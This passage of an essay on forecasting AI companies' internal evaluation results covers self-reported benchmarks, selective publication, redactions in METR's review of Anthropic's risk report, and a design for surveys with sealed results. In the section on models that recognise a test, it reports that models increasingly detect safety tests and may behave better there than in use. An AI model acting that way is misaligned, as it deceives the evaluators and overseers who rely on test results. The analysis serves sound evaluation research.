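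Seven of the eight scores came from the companies themselves, and the eighth from an outside evaluator whose result Mistral had endorsed. The seven were on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's. If the seven comparisons are independent, the standard error is about one point, so a slight upward bias is possible but a general exaggeration of five points is not. The check covers only one benchmark and one model from each company. Companies also have a good reason to report this test accurately, because outsiders can repeat it on any model they can use. Outsiders can't repeat a test on an unreleased model or inspect a company's record of who led its research.

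A company can also mislead readers with accurate figures by choosing which ones to publish. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one announcement. They think these lists are unlikely to include everything the developers tested. Some of the variety is innocent, since companies build models for different purposes, but a forecaster still can't count on a company publishing a particular score.

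Selective publication can make a bad forecaster look excellent. Suppose a company runs ten tests and its model passes five. One forecaster gave the model a 50% chance of passing each test, and another gave it 90%. Over all ten tests, the first forecaster's average Brier score is 0.25 and the second's is 0.41, so the first did better (lower is better). If the company publishes only the five passes, the second forecaster's average falls to 0.01 while the first's stays at 0.25.

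The public summary of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report sounds more certain than the private one, which is a less obvious form of selection. The public version, as Brinsa quotes it, said AI was making research faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that the speedup might plausibly exceed 2 overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

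A yes-or-no question about whether the speedup had reached 2 would have resolved to no on the public wording, but the private report did not settle the question. Asking forecasters for quantiles of Anthropic's central estimate would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but METR thinks the models Anthropic had in mid-July had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold.

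Anthropic also had the right to remove unpublished information from METR's November assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and which of its findings depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

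That is a reasonable argument for hiding how Anthropic achieved the speedup, but a weaker one for hiding a single summary figure, and Anthropic did let METR publish its overall estimate. A forecast survey needs little more than a summary figure, provided someone outside the company can see how it was produced.

### Conflicts of interest

Like participants in a trial, employees can influence the results they forecast, so organisers should not pay them for accuracy. An employee who forecast that Claude would lead 40% of the research could give it more tasks or credit it with a larger part in them. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public during METR's review. This gives everyone at the company an interest in how the results look.

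The direction of the bias is hard to guess. A high figure for automated research may attract investors, but it may also bring regulation or oblige the company to adopt stricter safeguards. Correcting all company figures downwards would therefore be a mistake. Organisers could instead collect and seal unpaid forecasts from employees, then compare them with the outsiders' forecasts. Anthropic already forecasts its future models' results, so this would add little work.

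### Models that recognise a test

Even when a company reports a test result honestly and completely, the result can be a poor guide to how a model will behave in use. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere, and The Information reports that AI models are getting better at recognising tests. Anthropic's Mythos model, for example, mentioned being in a test more often than the company's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

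When models can recognise a test, its results can become much less useful for predicting anything else. The results themselves need not become harder to predict, because a forecaster can allow for this. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being safe, and safe models pass a test 95% of the time. If unsafe models pass 20% of the time, seeing the result improves a forecaster's expected Brier score on whether the model is safe from 0.25 to about 0.11. If unsafe models recognise the test and pass 90% of the time, the expected score improves only to 0.248.

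Forecasts of a test result can be accurate even if the model recognised the test and would behave differently after release, so organisers should ask separate questions about the test result and about behaviour after release. They could also ask forecasters how often the model will mention being tested. The company can count these mentions in its records, though a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

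### A survey with sealed results

A sealed result is an existing result that forecasters can't see. Their forecasts can't change it, and the organisers can pay them within weeks. The following procedure would test whether outsiders can predict such results and whether seeing them helps.

1. Before a company runs its tests, it agrees with an outside reviewer on the questions, the method for each measurement and a date for publishing every result.
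2. The company runs the tests and gives the results to the reviewer, who checks the underlying records and seals the answers.
3. Every forecaster predicts the sealed results. They also predict later events that the company doesn't control, such as the model's score in an outside laboratory's tests or the result of the next trial with human users.
4. The organisers randomly divide the forecasters into two panels and show the sealed results to one of them. Both panels then forecast the later events again.
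5. The reviewer settles the questions about the sealed results, and the organisers pay each forecaster by a proper scoring rule.
6. When the later events have happened, the organisers score those forecasts and compare the panels.

Random assignment is important because people who volunteer to sign a confidentiality agreement may be better informed than those who refuse. Everyone should therefore agree to the same terms, including a promise not to trade on what they see, before learning which panel they are in. The forecasts from step 3 let the organisers check whether the two panels started out equally accurate. Both panels should spend the same time on their second forecasts, or the panel with access might do better just because it thought for longer.

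The company can publish a cryptographic hash of the file containing its sealed answer to prove later that it hasn't changed the answer. A hash is a short code that anyone can compute from a file but can't turn back into the file. The file should also contain a long random string. Otherwise, someone could compute the hash for every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. The hash doesn't prove that the original answer was honest, so the reviewer still has to check the records.

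METR has done much of what this reviewer would do. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to unpublished information about how the companies use them. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it saw the full text and commented on the redactions. METR's staff would have to stay out of the forecasting panels. A reviewer that needs a company's permission for its next visit may hesitate to embarrass that company, so the agreement should cover several rounds, and someone other than the company should pay the reviewer.

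The commitment to publish needs a penalty that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. If the company withholds a result, the reviewer should announce which question it concerned and still pay the forecasters on the true answer. Publishing individual scores could then reveal the withheld result. If a forecaster who said 30% missed by 12 points, the answer was 18% or 42%. If another who said 40% missed by two points, it must have been 42%. The organisers can avoid this by publishing only each panel's average score over many questions, and forecasters would have to keep their payments confidential.

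A third panel could see only the redacted version that the company plans to release. The difference in accuracy between its forecasts of later events and those of the panel with full access would measure how much the redactions reduced the public's ability to predict those events. Anthropic and its critics could then use such a measurement when they argue about the redactions in METR's assessment.

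The organisers would learn little from one round at one company about whether internal results help forecasters predict later events. Even if those results are informative enough to move forecasts from 50% to 80% or 20%, the organisers need about 28 independent events, and adding forecasters doesn't reduce that number. With four companies and two unrelated events per company in each round, this would take four rounds. The organisers could start learning sooner whether outsiders can predict the sealed results, because those questions resolve as soon as the reviewer opens the files.
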